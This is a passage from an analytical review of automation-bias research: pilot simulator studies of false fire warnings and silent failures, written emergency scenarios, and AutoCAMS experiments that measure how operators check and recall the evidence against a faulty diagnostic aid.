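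Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who carried out the steps from memory. They concluded that working from memory and relying on an automatic checklist both discourage crews from gathering information. Deference to the computer as an authority does not easily explain this, because a pilot working from memory has no computer to defer to. A simpler explanation for both cases is that people stop asking whether a procedure is the right one once it is under way.

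### One false fire and several silent failures

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested omission and commission errors with separate events. The participants were professional pilots of glass-cockpit airliners, where screens replace most of the dials, and each flew alone. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.

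The silent failures involved routine changes to altitude, heading or radio frequency. The automation failed to load or execute the change and gave no warning. The omission rate reached 55%.

Unlike a student waiting for a needle to enter the red, a pilot who has just entered a new heading knows what should happen next and where to see whether it has. Pilots therefore had a cue of sorts to check for the silent failures, but they still missed many of them. Either they did not look back at the display after entering the change, or they looked and saw the value they expected instead of the one shown. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported something like the second explanation in 2007. Pilots often failed to grasp that the autopilot had changed mode even when they had looked at the indicator that showed it.

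It is unknown how much of the 55% the automation caused. Pilots also get frequencies wrong when they tune radios by hand. Aviation Today called the student experiment the first to directly compare cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, so the pilot study had no such baseline.

The researchers tested for commission errors with a single event. The aircraft's engine indicating and crew alerting system (EICAS), which displays engine readings and warnings, showed a warning for an engine fire that did not exist. Before the flight, the pilots had received a reminder that five other indicators of fire were available. None of the five supported the warning, but every pilot shut down the engine.

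On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This rules out the defence that pilots regard the message as sufficient grounds for shutting the engine down. They broke a rule they endorsed, at least when asked about it afterwards.

They may not have known they were breaking it. A pilot who checked only some of the indicators could weigh each reading sensibly and still shut the engine down. In an invented example, a fire message is right 20 times for every time it is wrong. Each of the other five indicators appears in 80% of real fires, independently of the rest, and never without a fire. Leaving a burning engine running is 50 times as bad as shutting down a healthy one, so shutting down is better whenever the chance of fire is above 1 in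 51, or about 2%.

| Indicators checked, all normal | Chance that the fire is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

On these numbers, the pilot should shut down the engine even after four normal readings and leave it running only after all five. In a real engine the indicators are not independent. A small fire might leave several of them unchanged, so even five normal readings would be less reassuring. A shutdown rate of 100% could therefore come from pilots who checked two or three gauges, found nothing, and didn't want to spend more time checking while an engine might be burning. It doesn't require that they ignored the gauges or overruled them.

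### Remembering signs that were not there

When the pilots described how they had decided, 67% of them remembered signs of fire besides the message, although the simulator had shown none. The researchers called this phantom memory, and there are at least three explanations for it.

One possible explanation is that the pilots misread the gauges at the time. A pilot who has just read "ENGINE FIRE" expects a high temperature, and may see one in a quick glance at a normal reading. The pilot would then be accurately remembering what they seemed to see.

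Alternatively, the pilots may have constructed the memory later, filling in the usual details of an engine fire because they believed they had dealt with one. The shutdown may have contributed, because shutting down an engine makes its readings abnormal, and a pilot could easily remember those readings as having come before the decision.

The pilots may also have been justifying themselves. When a researcher asked why they had shut down an engine, many would have been reluctant to say that they had acted on one message after a reminder about five other indicators. They weren't necessarily lying, since people can come to believe a respectable reason for something they did in a hurry. The questionnaire could have added to this pressure if it asked whether the message alone was sufficient before it asked what else the pilot had seen.

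Each explanation of phantom memory fits more than one account of the error, so the memory does not prove that the pilots never checked the other indicators. Inferring that they never checked assumes that pilots who looked would have known the indicators were normal. A pilot who checked nothing could have filled in the missing signs afterwards. A pilot who looked without processing what the gauges showed could have done the same, or could have misread them at the time. A pilot who saw that the gauges were normal but sided with the message anyway would have had the strongest need to justify the decision.

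The result counts somewhat against the discounting account in its plain form, since two thirds of these pilots later described signs that agreed with the warning, not signs that conflicted with it. The account could still hold if they forgot or concealed the conflict, but that would need its own evidence. The remaining third, who did not invent supporting signs, are harder to interpret. They may have known the gauges were normal, or may just have admitted that they had no idea.

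Mosier's 2001 study of professional aircrews repeated the false fire warning with two pilots in the cockpit and again found phantom memory. Two crews left the engine running and correctly reported that no other indicator had shown a fire. Their reports seem to support the attentional account, since the crews who knew what the gauges showed acted on it, but two crews are very few, and like the others they gave their reports after the decision. A crew that leaves an engine running also has a reason to remember normal gauges, and people in both groups remembered things that supported what they had done.

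To separate the explanations, researchers would have to test the pilot's memory before it has time to change. They could freeze the simulator and blank the screens just before the pilot acts, then ask what the engine temperature was. Recording which indicators the pilot checked would also help. Researchers working with a simulated life-support system later combined such a record with a recall test.

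### Accountability that pilots already feel

Mosier and colleagues told some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, although similar instructions reduced both omission and commission errors among students. The instruction may have added little for professional pilots because they already answer for their decisions on every flight and take regular simulator tests.

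The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who reported an internalised sense of accountability for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation checked it against other cues more often and made fewer errors. The researchers chose this analysis post hoc, after the planned comparison had found nothing. It is also correlational, and careful pilots might have checked more often whether or not they felt accountable. If the pilots reported their sense of accountability after the flight, those who had noticed the automation's errors had good reason to call themselves responsible.

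Every pilot shut down the engine, so those who felt accountable must have made that commission error as often as those who did not, and any difference in the number of errors must have come from the silent failures. The finding links felt accountability to checking and to fewer omissions, which fits the attentional account of omission errors, but it cannot show whether feeling accountable also protects against wrong prompts. Similarly, an intervention could have made pilots much better at resisting false alarms yet looked useless in the planned comparison, if all of them still shut down this particular engine.

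### A second pilot, and events that matter more

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In the 2001 study, however, automation bias persisted in crews, and having a second pilot brought no apparent benefit. Skitka points out that the design was weak because the simulation at NASA Ames tested only two-person crews, with no matching group of pilots flying alone. The crews therefore have to be compared with the solo pilots from a separate experiment in 1998. The student experiment tested both individuals and pairs and also found no advantage for pairs. This makes the pilot result more believable, although students doing multiplication problems are a poor substitute for trained first officers.

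A second pilot should help more with silent failures than with a false fire warning, because two pilots can watch the displays independently for silent failures but both read the false warning at the same moment. If one calls out "engine fire" and reaches for the handle, the other has two apparent sources of evidence for a fire, though both come from one faulty message. The pilots' memories of the event are not independent either, since two people who talk an event over may agree on a version that neither saw.

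The 2001 study also found that pilots made fewer omission errors when the failure mattered more to the flight. This fits the sampling argument about missed signals much better than the idea that pilots hand the aircraft over to the computer and stop watching. In the sampling argument, a glance is worthwhile only if the failure it might catch is serious enough. A pilot with limited attention should check the altitude more carefully than a radio frequency, because a wrong altitude can put the aircraft in another's path, while a wrong frequency usually means some silence and a second call.

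Something other than importance may have drawn the pilots' attention, though. Cockpit designers put the most important readings where pilots look most often, so a pilot would catch an altitude error more easily than a frequency error even without caring more about it. A pilot also gets repeated chances to notice that the aircraft is staying at the wrong altitude, but may get no sign that the radio is on the wrong frequency until somebody expects a reply. To isolate the effect of importance, an experimenter would have to keep the display and the timing the same and change only what is at stake.

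### A lopsided comparison

Together, the pilot studies suggest that importance has opposite effects on the two errors. When more was at stake, pilots missed fewer of the failures that the automation did not report, but nearly all of them followed the wrong prompt in the most serious event. This contrast is less striking because the evidence for the two effects isn't comparable. The commission result rests on one false fire warning, while the omission result covers several routine events.

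Each pilot faced only one event, so the researchers could not tell pilots who always follow wrong prompts from those who follow them only for fire. They also could not vary the stakes, and a false message about a radio frequency might have fooled hardly anyone. A 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy offers some evidence from flight planning, a calmer task. When the computer suggested a route early on, pilots leaned towards it even if it was poor. Wrong prompts can therefore sway pilots without an emergency, but the comparison is loose because no single gauge can show a pilot that a suggested route is poor.

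Pilots also have reasons to act on a fire warning that have little to do with automation. They train to respond to fire quickly, and waiting is riskier than shutting down an engine, since an airliner can fly on its remaining engine but may not survive an uncontrolled fire. Pilots also mostly encounter engine fires in simulator training, where the warning accompanies a simulated fire, so with repeated practice they learn that a fire warning in a simulator means a fire.

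A balanced experiment would vary the type of failure and the stakes independently, so that pilots faced minor and serious examples of each type. A serious failure to warn would be an engine fire that the warning system did not report. The 1992 scenario came close, because the computer did not flag the problem with the right engine. But a misleading indication about the left engine appeared at the same time, so we cannot tell how many crews would have noticed the right engine if the computer had given no indication at all.

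## Scenarios that show the computer and the gauges side by side

There is no record of what the students in the flight task or the pilots in the simulator had seen before they followed a wrong prompt. Skitka avoided this problem in three further studies for the NASA report. Students read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, then chose which to follow. Both readings were on the page, so nobody could miss the gauges.

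A preference for the computer would therefore be evidence of discounting, while the lack of one would suggest that people in the flight task followed the wrong prompts because they never checked the gauges. Skitka thought discounting would be very hard to prevent through training or design, whereas a better display might be enough to make people check.

### Three written emergencies

Seventy students answered the aircraft scenario, which Skitka based on the 1992 engine emergency with electronic checklists. In the scenario, the pilot hears a bang, the plane handles badly and the pilot smells smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off. The gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Before going on, each student had to state what the computer recommended and what the gauges implied.

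Each student then made 18 choices about which engine to turn off. The computer and the gauges were each right 90%, 80% or 50% of the time, in every combination. (Parts of the NASA report give the top figure as 99%.) The nearest airport was either close or far. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges −1, so a student with no preference would average about zero.

In the remaining two scenarios, students chose between acting and doing nothing. In one, 69 students imagined driving home late at night in a new car. Half read that the car's computer signaled them to stop because the engine had no oil pressure, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed a problem and the computer detected none. In the other, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear plant where either the computer or the gauges indicated that the reactor was overheating. An emergency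 shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours. This scenario used only the 90% and 80% reliabilities, because reliability had affected choices so consistently in the other two scenarios.

### No general preference for the computer

| Scenario | Students | Mean score (standard deviation) | Choices that followed the computer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine | 70 | 0.01 (0.35) | 50.5% | 46–55% |
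| Car | 69 | −0.01 (0.51) | 49.5% | 43–56% |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 (0.63) | 52% | 44–60% |

The intervals follow from the reported standard deviations. They rule out a strong general preference for the computer but not a slight one.

In the aircraft scenario, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. The distance to the airport made no difference, and there was no reason it should, because turning off either engine by mistake is equally dangerous when the airport is far away.

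Individual scores in this scenario clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka inferred that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges, but the way students broke ties could also produce exactly these scores. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 choices, the gauges were more reliable in six, and the two were equal in six. A student who always followed the more reliable source would score (6 − 6 + 6)/18 = 0.33 by giving every tie to the computer, or −0.33 by giving every tie to the gauges. Many of these students may therefore have differed only in what they chose when the two sources were equally reliable.

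In the nuclear scenario, scores were spread fairly evenly from −1 to +1. This is poor evidence that students felt strongly about computers, because a student who always shut the reactor down scored +1 if the computer had indicated a shutdown and −1 if the gauges had.

Skitka also gave the students personality questionnaires. In the aircraft scenario, students who leaned towards the computer were more closed-minded. In the car scenario they were less tolerant of ambiguity, and in the nuclear scenario they were fonder of order. No trait predicted the choice in more than one scenario. With at least ten scales in each study, one or two such correlations would probably appear by chance.

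### A preference for acting

Whether a source called for action did sway students. In the nuclear scenario, the average score was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. These scores mean that students shut the reactor down 68% of the time when the computer called for it and 69% of the time when the gauges did, so the source of the call made almost no difference.

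The car scenario gave a similar result. In eight of the nine combinations of reliability, students were more inclined to follow a source if it indicated that they should stop. The exception was the least reliable computer paired with the most reliable gauges, where students followed the gauges equally often whether or not the gauges indicated that they should stop.

Risk changed the size of the effect. Students preferred to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one. They preferred to shut down the reactor whether or not overheating threatened anyone's health, but the preference was much stronger when overheating could release radioactivity.

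Skitka called this an action bias, because students acted on the less reliable source. But reliability alone can't determine the right choice when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a source that is right 80% of the time reports that the reactor is overheating, and an independent source that is right 90% of the time reports that it isn't. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand, its probability is now

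(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

Shutting down is then the better choice if a missed overheating is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown, and a release of radioactivity surely is. If the starting probability of overheating were only 1 in 1,000, a missed overheating would have to be about 2,250 times as bad. The scenario didn't give a starting probability, so students could reasonably have disagreed about what to do. Their sensitivity to risk looks more like a rough weighing of harms than a reflex.

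A preference for acting, whether or not it is rational, could partly explain why students in the flight task did worse with wrong prompts than with silent failures, since the prompts usually called for a button press and silence called for no action. It is probably not the whole reason, because those students knew that the gauges were always accurate. The scenarios never included such a gauge, but students who had read theirs had no uncertainty left to resolve by acting.

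*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports a related asymmetry in a live task. Students in a simulated chemical plant decided whether to rework containers that an alarm had flagged, while also ordering supplies. In one experiment they could check a container first, which took about eight seconds and interrupted the ordering. A correct decision earned two points, and either kind of wrong decision lost two.

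In one group, 90% of the alarms were true; in another, 90% were false. Checking an alarm removed a 10% risk of error in both groups and was worth 0.4 points on average. Yet the group with mostly true alarms often followed them without checking, while the group with mostly false alarms checked nearly all of them instead of ignoring them. Participants accepted a small risk of reworking a good container but not an equal risk of letting a bad one through.

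The chemical-plant story might have made missed faults seem especially dangerous, so Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, repeated the comparison with a low-risk task and a neutrally named "assistant system". They found almost exactly the same pattern and called it a general commission bias.

Unlike Skitka's scenarios, neither study can separate a preference for acting from deference to the aid, because the aid's cue and the call to act came together. But one result from Manzey and colleagues counts against a preference for acting as such. In an experiment where checking was impossible, one group's alarm system missed so many faults that 59% of its green lights were wrong. The best policy was to rework every container, but only two of the ten participants treated nearly all green lights as alarms. Uncertainty alone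 didn't make most of them act. People may also need a sign that action is needed, which one source always gave in the car and nuclear scenarios.

### From paper to a live task

The scenarios hold checking (v) and noticing (n) close to 1 in the earlier formula, P(commission) = 1 − v·n·r, so commission errors depend mainly on the weight people give to the contradiction (r). That weight appeared to be high, at least when both sources recommended an action. If r was also close to 1 in the flight task, where students followed 65% of wrong prompts, they must have checked the gauges and noticed the conflict only about 35% of the time. Skitka drew roughly this conclusion, that people fail to look for evidence before acting and that omission and commission errors are more alike than different.

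The inference assumes that r is the same in the scenarios and the flight task. If r fell to 0.6 in the flight task, students would have noticed the conflict 58% of the time and sided with the aid in 40% of those cases. The scenarios show that people don't automatically discount gauges when a computer disagrees, but people might sometimes do so while keeping a moving circle lined up.

The format of the scenarios probably made the gauges easier to weigh properly. Students had no other task and no deadline, and the questions differed mainly in two percentages, which makes people more likely to compare those percentages. Outside such a study, people usually have to learn an aid's reliability by using it. People are well known to decide differently when odds are described to them than when they learn the odds from experience (Chen et al., 2016).

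Authority may work by leading people to overestimate an aid's accuracy and so give it too much weight. But the scenarios also stated the percentages, and a student who has just read that the computer is right 80% of the time is unlikely to make that mistake. The scenarios therefore tested only whether people prefer a computer to an equally accurate gauge, which is narrower than the discounting account. This objection matters less for the flight task, where the gauges were perfect, than for a real cockpit.

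Participants in a paper scenario also have no one to answer to. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* formally models people who consider a mistake worse if they made it against a recommendation. Suppose a pilot has read the gauges and puts the chance of fire at 20%. If a needless shutdown counts as 1 and a missed fire as 3, the expected loss is 0.6 for leaving the engine running and 0.8 for shutting it down. If missing a fire against the computer's advice adds blame that counts as 2 more, the expected loss from leaving the engine running rises to 1.0, and the pilot shuts it down. The pilot follows the wrong prompt despite having checked the gauges and believed them.

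According to *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), the distortion is larger when the evidence is noisier, so it should matter less in the flight task, where participants could settle the question by glancing at a gauge.

Adding live demands doesn't necessarily bring discounting back. When 90% of the alarms in the chemical-plant task were false, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time, so those who looked at clear data evidently acted on the data even with another task waiting. But an aid that is wrong nine times in ten has little authority to defer to. When Manzey and colleagues added a third task, students checked less, and once 70% of the alarms were true, they obeyed most of them without checking. So workload lowered v, as the attentional account predicts. The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions*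 (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, suggests that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

Higher stakes may also work differently when people can check. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016) reports that people rechecked more often when they perceived a higher risk. The students reading scenarios had nothing to recheck, so risk could only change which option they chose. In a live task, a higher risk could make people both more willing to act on a prompt and more likely to discover that the prompt is wrong.

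People sometimes side with a machine even when they can see the conflict. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), participants who had diagnosed themselves readily gave up their diagnosis when an AI system offered a different one. They could hardly have overlooked the disagreement. However, a layperson's guess about an illness is much weaker evidence than a gauge reading, so switching may have been sensible.

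The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of suggestions labelled as AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effect of attitude could come from discounting or from less careful checking. The effect of effort suggests a possibility that Skitka's two options leave out. Someone may check the evidence, see that the aid is wrong, and leave the mistake because fixing it is too much trouble.

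## A simulated life-support system that records what operators check

The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured how often people in a live task check an aid's advice and follow it anyway, which neither the flight task nor the written scenarios could measure. They used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. AutoCAMS hides its readings until the operator clicks on them, so the researchers had a record of every reading the operator checked.

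Five subsystems keep cabin conditions, such as oxygen, pressure and temperature, within limits. They run automatically until something breaks, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. An automated aid called AFIRA then turns on an alarm and displays a diagnosis. In the basic version, the student sends a repair order, which takes a minute to work, and meanwhile controls the faulty subsystem by hand. The student must also attend to two side tasks: recording one of the readings every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at unpredictable moments.

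AFIRA can fail by raising no alarm when something breaks, or by giving a wrong diagnosis. The experimenters can make its alarms unreliable and its diagnoses perfect, or the reverse, so students can learn about one weakness without the other.

### What counts as a full check

Clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph opens it for ten seconds. The Berlin group worked out in advance which readings a student needs to confirm or refute each diagnosis. In the version described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), checking a diagnosis takes two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for those of medium difficulty. The hardest faults take two readings plus two interventions in the system to rule out a similar fault.

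The checking score is the share of these steps that the student completes between the alarm and the repair order. A student who opens three of four readings scores 0.75 whether or not the diagnosis is right, which avoids the circular reasoning described earlier.

The score compares students with complete verification, so a low score does not prove complacency. A student who skips a reading after a dozen correct diagnoses may be acting reasonably. These students had less excuse than most operators, though, because a check usually took only a few clicks and the experimenters had warned them to check.

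The measure for alarms is cruder. While AFIRA is silent, students have no diagnosis to verify, so there is no list of readings they need to open. The group instead counted how many readings a student opened per minute in the two minutes before each fault. This measures how often students checked readings, but not whether they checked the relevant ones.

### Training with missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with AFIRA after being warned that it could fail. For one group, AFIRA detected and correctly diagnosed all ten practice faults. For the other group, it missed two of the ten, but every diagnosis it gave was correct.

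All the students then worked with AFIRA for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. AFIRA handled the first nine, the 11th and the 12th correctly. It raised no alarm for the 10th or 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| Measure | Only warned of failures | Had met missed alarms | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute during silence | 14.43 | 19.06 | F(1, 21) = 4.37, p < .05 |
| Missed the first silent failure | 80% | 18.2% | Fisher's exact test, one-tailed, p < .01 |
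| Missed the second silent failure | 22.2% | 18.2% | No visible difference |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% | No significant difference |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% | No significant difference |

Experiencing missed alarms in training thus made students check the system more when no alarm sounded and miss fewer silent failures, but it didn't noticeably change how they handled diagnoses. A warning alone did little, since four in five students who had only been warned missed the first silent failure. Experiencing that failure helped them far more, and by the second one they did about as well as the others.

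The percentages imply that the group that had met missed alarms had 11 students. The other group should have had 12, but its percentages imply ten at the first silent failure and nine at the second. The result would still hold if both missing students had caught the first failure, with a one-tailed p of about 0.03. The difference in looking is less robust, because an F of 4.37 only just reaches significance.

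The extra looks were also too few to explain the fall in omission errors by themselves. Students who had only been warned opened a reading about every four seconds, yet 80% of them missed the failure. If each look had the same independent chance of revealing the fault, a third more looks would have reduced the misses only to about 74%. Students who caught the first silent failure also did not differ significantly from those who missed it in how much they looked.

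Most of the improvement therefore probably came from students choosing more useful readings, taking in more of what the readings showed, or being readier to act without an alarm. In the formula for omission errors, P(omission) = 1 − s·d·a, training may have raised d and a as well as s. During training, students practiced by writing down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after every 20-minute unit how well they had done.

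The timing of the wrong diagnosis weakens the result for commission errors. It came last, after both silent failures, so by then the students who had only been warned had met missed alarms too. The experiment therefore compared students who had met four missed alarms with students who had met two. The checking scores don't have this problem, since they come from the first nine faults, and they also showed no difference. The 74% rate of commission errors is high for people who had just worked through two failures of the same aid, and it suggests that most did not apply anything they learned from those failures to the diagnosis.

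Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent phenomena, partly because students who made one error were no more likely to make the other. But with 23 students, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant, so the experiment would usually have missed a moderate one, such as the 0.29 that off-loading responsibility alone would have produced among Skitka's students.

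### Training with wrong diagnoses

Bahner and colleagues also describe the reverse experiment, reported by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in 2006, in which some students met wrong diagnoses during training. These students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not open more readings while AFIRA was silent. This last result came from an exploratory analysis, and Bahner and colleagues say it has no clear-cut interpretation.

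A fuller report of the work, with 24 participants, followed in 2008. According to Manzey and colleagues, five of them, or 21%, followed the wrong diagnosis. Five people are too few to compare two training groups with any confidence.

The second experiment in the 2012 paper, with 88 students, gives a better estimate. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end. Of the 44 students who had received an early wrong diagnosis, two (4.5%) followed the one at the end, compared with nine (20%) of the other 44. Manzey and colleagues report χ²(1) = 5.10, p < .03. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives p just under 0.05.

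| Experience | Looking during silence | Omission errors | Checking of diagnoses | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | Rose | Fell at the first silent failure | No change found | No change found |
| Wrong diagnoses | No change found (exploratory) | No count reported | Rose | Fell from 20% to 4.5% |

Together, the experiments show a double dissociation in checking, though one part of it rests on an exploratory null result. The dissociation is incomplete for the errors themselves, because none of these experiments showed that encountering wrong diagnoses leaves omission errors unchanged. The table also combines experiments with different students, faults and amounts of practice. A single experiment that crossed both kinds of training with both kinds of failure would be much more convincing.

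Even a complete double dissociation could come from the single learning process described earlier. In the missed-alarm training, AFIRA missed two faults in ten and diagnosed the other eight correctly. A student who learned this would watch more closely when AFIRA gave no alarm and keep trusting its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues call such discrimination desirable. Students might not have discriminated this way, since Muir and Moray had found in 1996 that distrust of one function spread to others.

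So "independent" is true of what students expect from alarms and diagnoses, but not necessarily of what goes wrong when they err.

A longer run of correct advice did not seem to make students more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Among the 44 students without the early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if complacency built up with success, more students would be expected to follow the wrong diagnosis after the longer run.

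How much people say they trust an aid is also a poor guide to whether they will check it. Manzey and colleagues measured both trust and checking across four half-hour blocks. One early wrong diagnosis sharply lowered students' trust in AFIRA, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it. These students did not check less as their trust returned, and still opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students who had not experienced the early failure.

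Students unexpectedly checked more when they were tired. The Berlin group ran the simulation with 32 students, once by day and once in the early hours after more than 20 hours awake. At night, the students opened more of the necessary readings (97% against 92%) and spent about three seconds longer on each diagnosis. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis by day and the other half at night. Seven of the 16 who received it by day followed it, compared with only one of the 16 who received it at night.

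Tired people seem to have doubted themselves and prioritized checking over responding to the icon, which they did more slowly. If they had simply had less attention to spare, they should have checked less. The result fits the attentional account in that errors fell where checking rose. It also suggests that people decide where their attention goes, at least for a few hours in a fairly quiet task.

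### Opening every reading and still following the aid

Students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the missed-alarm experiment were already checking less before it appeared. They opened 49% of the relevant readings across the first nine faults, while students who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened 89% (F(1, 21) = 15.01, p < .01). This is direct evidence that insufficient checking contributes to commission errors, because the researchers measured checking before the error occurred.

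Incomplete checking doesn't account for every error. About 20% of the 17 students who followed the wrong diagnosis (three or four people) had opened everything they needed to refute it.

The share was larger in the first experiment of the 2012 paper, which had 56 students in four equal groups. One group worked without an aid throughout. The second group's aid only gave a diagnosis, the third's also listed what to do, and the fourth's carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

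In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 members diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to diagnose, so most of these errors came from having the aid.

The version of the aid that could do the whole repair misled five of 14 participants, compared with six for the version that only gave a diagnosis and seven for the one that also listed actions. If people defer to an aid because it seems capable, the first version should have misled the most people. However, the groups are too small to rule out a modest effect of authority, and Manzey and colleagues varied what the aid did, not how expert it seemed.

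Of the 18 students who erred, 11 had opened every necessary reading. The table sets this result beside those of the other two experiments.

| Experiment | Met a wrong diagnosis | Followed it | Had checked too little | Had checked everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | 13 or 14 | 3 or 4 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

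Altogether, about 40% of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at all the evidence against it. The share ranges from a fifth to three fifths, partly perhaps because the lists of readings students were scored on differed in length, and a shorter list is easier to complete. Bahner and colleagues counted all the relevant readings, and students checked about 60% of them on average. The 2012 paper also used a shorter list of strictly necessary readings, and students checked about 93% of those on average.

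The longer list shows that students in the first 2012 experiment opened fewer of the merely useful readings as the session went on but kept opening nearly all the necessary ones. A researcher who counted only the total number of looks would have mistaken this for growing complacency. Students did skip some necessary steps, completing 97.6% of them for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students whose aid did the whole repair tended to open the readings but skip the interventions.

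Manzey and colleagues doubted that the 11 students who had checked everything were good evidence for discounting, although they look like it when taken alone. The doubt came from how long students spent on each reading. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply when the readings failed to match it. Those who followed it spent no longer per reading than they had when the aid was right (F(1, 35) = 12.13, p < .01 for the difference between the groups). Noticing a conflict and weighing it against the aid's advice should have taken some extra time, so their steady pace suggests that they never noticed one.

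This inference has two gaps. First, a student who thinks "the computer probably knows better" can discount a reading in a fraction of a second. Second, the timing comparison averaged all 18 students who erred, including the seven who had not checked everything, so it could have hidden a few who thought for a while before discounting a reading. Asking students what they had seen is a more direct test.

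### Testing what students had taken in

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported such a test in *Misuse of automation* (2010), using the 88 students already described. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. The student then had to state what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to one another. The researchers could compare the answers with the log of clicks.

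Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log had recorded clicks on both. Only one of the eleven knew about all the contradictory evidence, and he could give no clear reason for following AFIRA anyway.

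Only four of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked, compared with four of the five who had checked everything and still accepted it. The second group is very small, but a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 times.

The mistake about nitrogen flow is a small version of the phantom memory that Mosier and colleagues first found in airline pilots. The three students remembered a standard flow, which would have supported AFIRA's wrong diagnosis. Unlike in the pilot study, the log proves that they had opened the reading, and they took the test immediately after deciding. Their memories had less time to change, so the error is more likely to have arisen while they were looking at the reading.

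This does not establish what happened in those seconds. As with the pilots, the students may have misread the display or filled in the flow afterwards, and either would count as looking without processing. But a student could also have seen the low flow, followed AFIRA anyway, and then adjusted the memory to fit the decision. Stopping the simulation just before the student decided would have ruled out this last possibility more firmly.

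The comparison with the 77 students who caught the error also makes the test look slightly stronger than it is. Someone who spots a contradiction stops, thinks about it and rejects the diagnosis, all of which makes the reading memorable. A fairer comparison would be with students who had just accepted a *correct* diagnosis. If they too forgot what they had seen, shallow checking is normal and causes an error only on the rare occasion when the aid is wrong. The constant pace in the earlier experiment suggests this, since the students who erred treated the wrong diagnosis just like the correct ones.

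### Three sources of commission errors

Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that people follow wrong advice because they check too little, check without processing what they see, or know about the contradiction and discount it. These reasons correspond to v, n and r in the formula P(commission) = 1 − v·n·r, and we can use the recall test to replace the invented values with measured ones.

Six of the 88 students failed at the checking stage, so v = 82/88 = 0.93. Four of the remaining 82 failed to notice the contradiction, so n = 78/82 = 0.95. One of the remaining 78 followed the aid anyway, so r = 77/78 = 0.99. The product is 0.875, the proportion who did not err, which matches the 12.5% who did. The calculation assumes that everyone who rejected the diagnosis had checked enough to do so and had not just guessed.

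The share of errors that involved discounting is very uncertain, because one case in 11 is compatible with a true share anywhere from almost nothing to about 41%. The rate of discounting among students who noticed the contradiction is much better established, because it is based on 78 students. The upper limit of its 95% interval is about 7%. When these students knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA, they almost always believed the readings.

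The count may still be somewhat too low, because anyone who left out a necessary reading went into the group that checked too little, whatever they had seen in the readings they did open. A student who opened one reading, saw that it looked wrong, and decided to trust AFIRA without checking further would have discounted evidence but still been put in that group.

The setting also gave the students little reason to discount the readings. The readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and the students had trained for hours to interpret them. They had known AFIRA only briefly and had heard that it was imperfect. A doctor with an ambiguous X-ray and a respected system has far more reason to side with the system.

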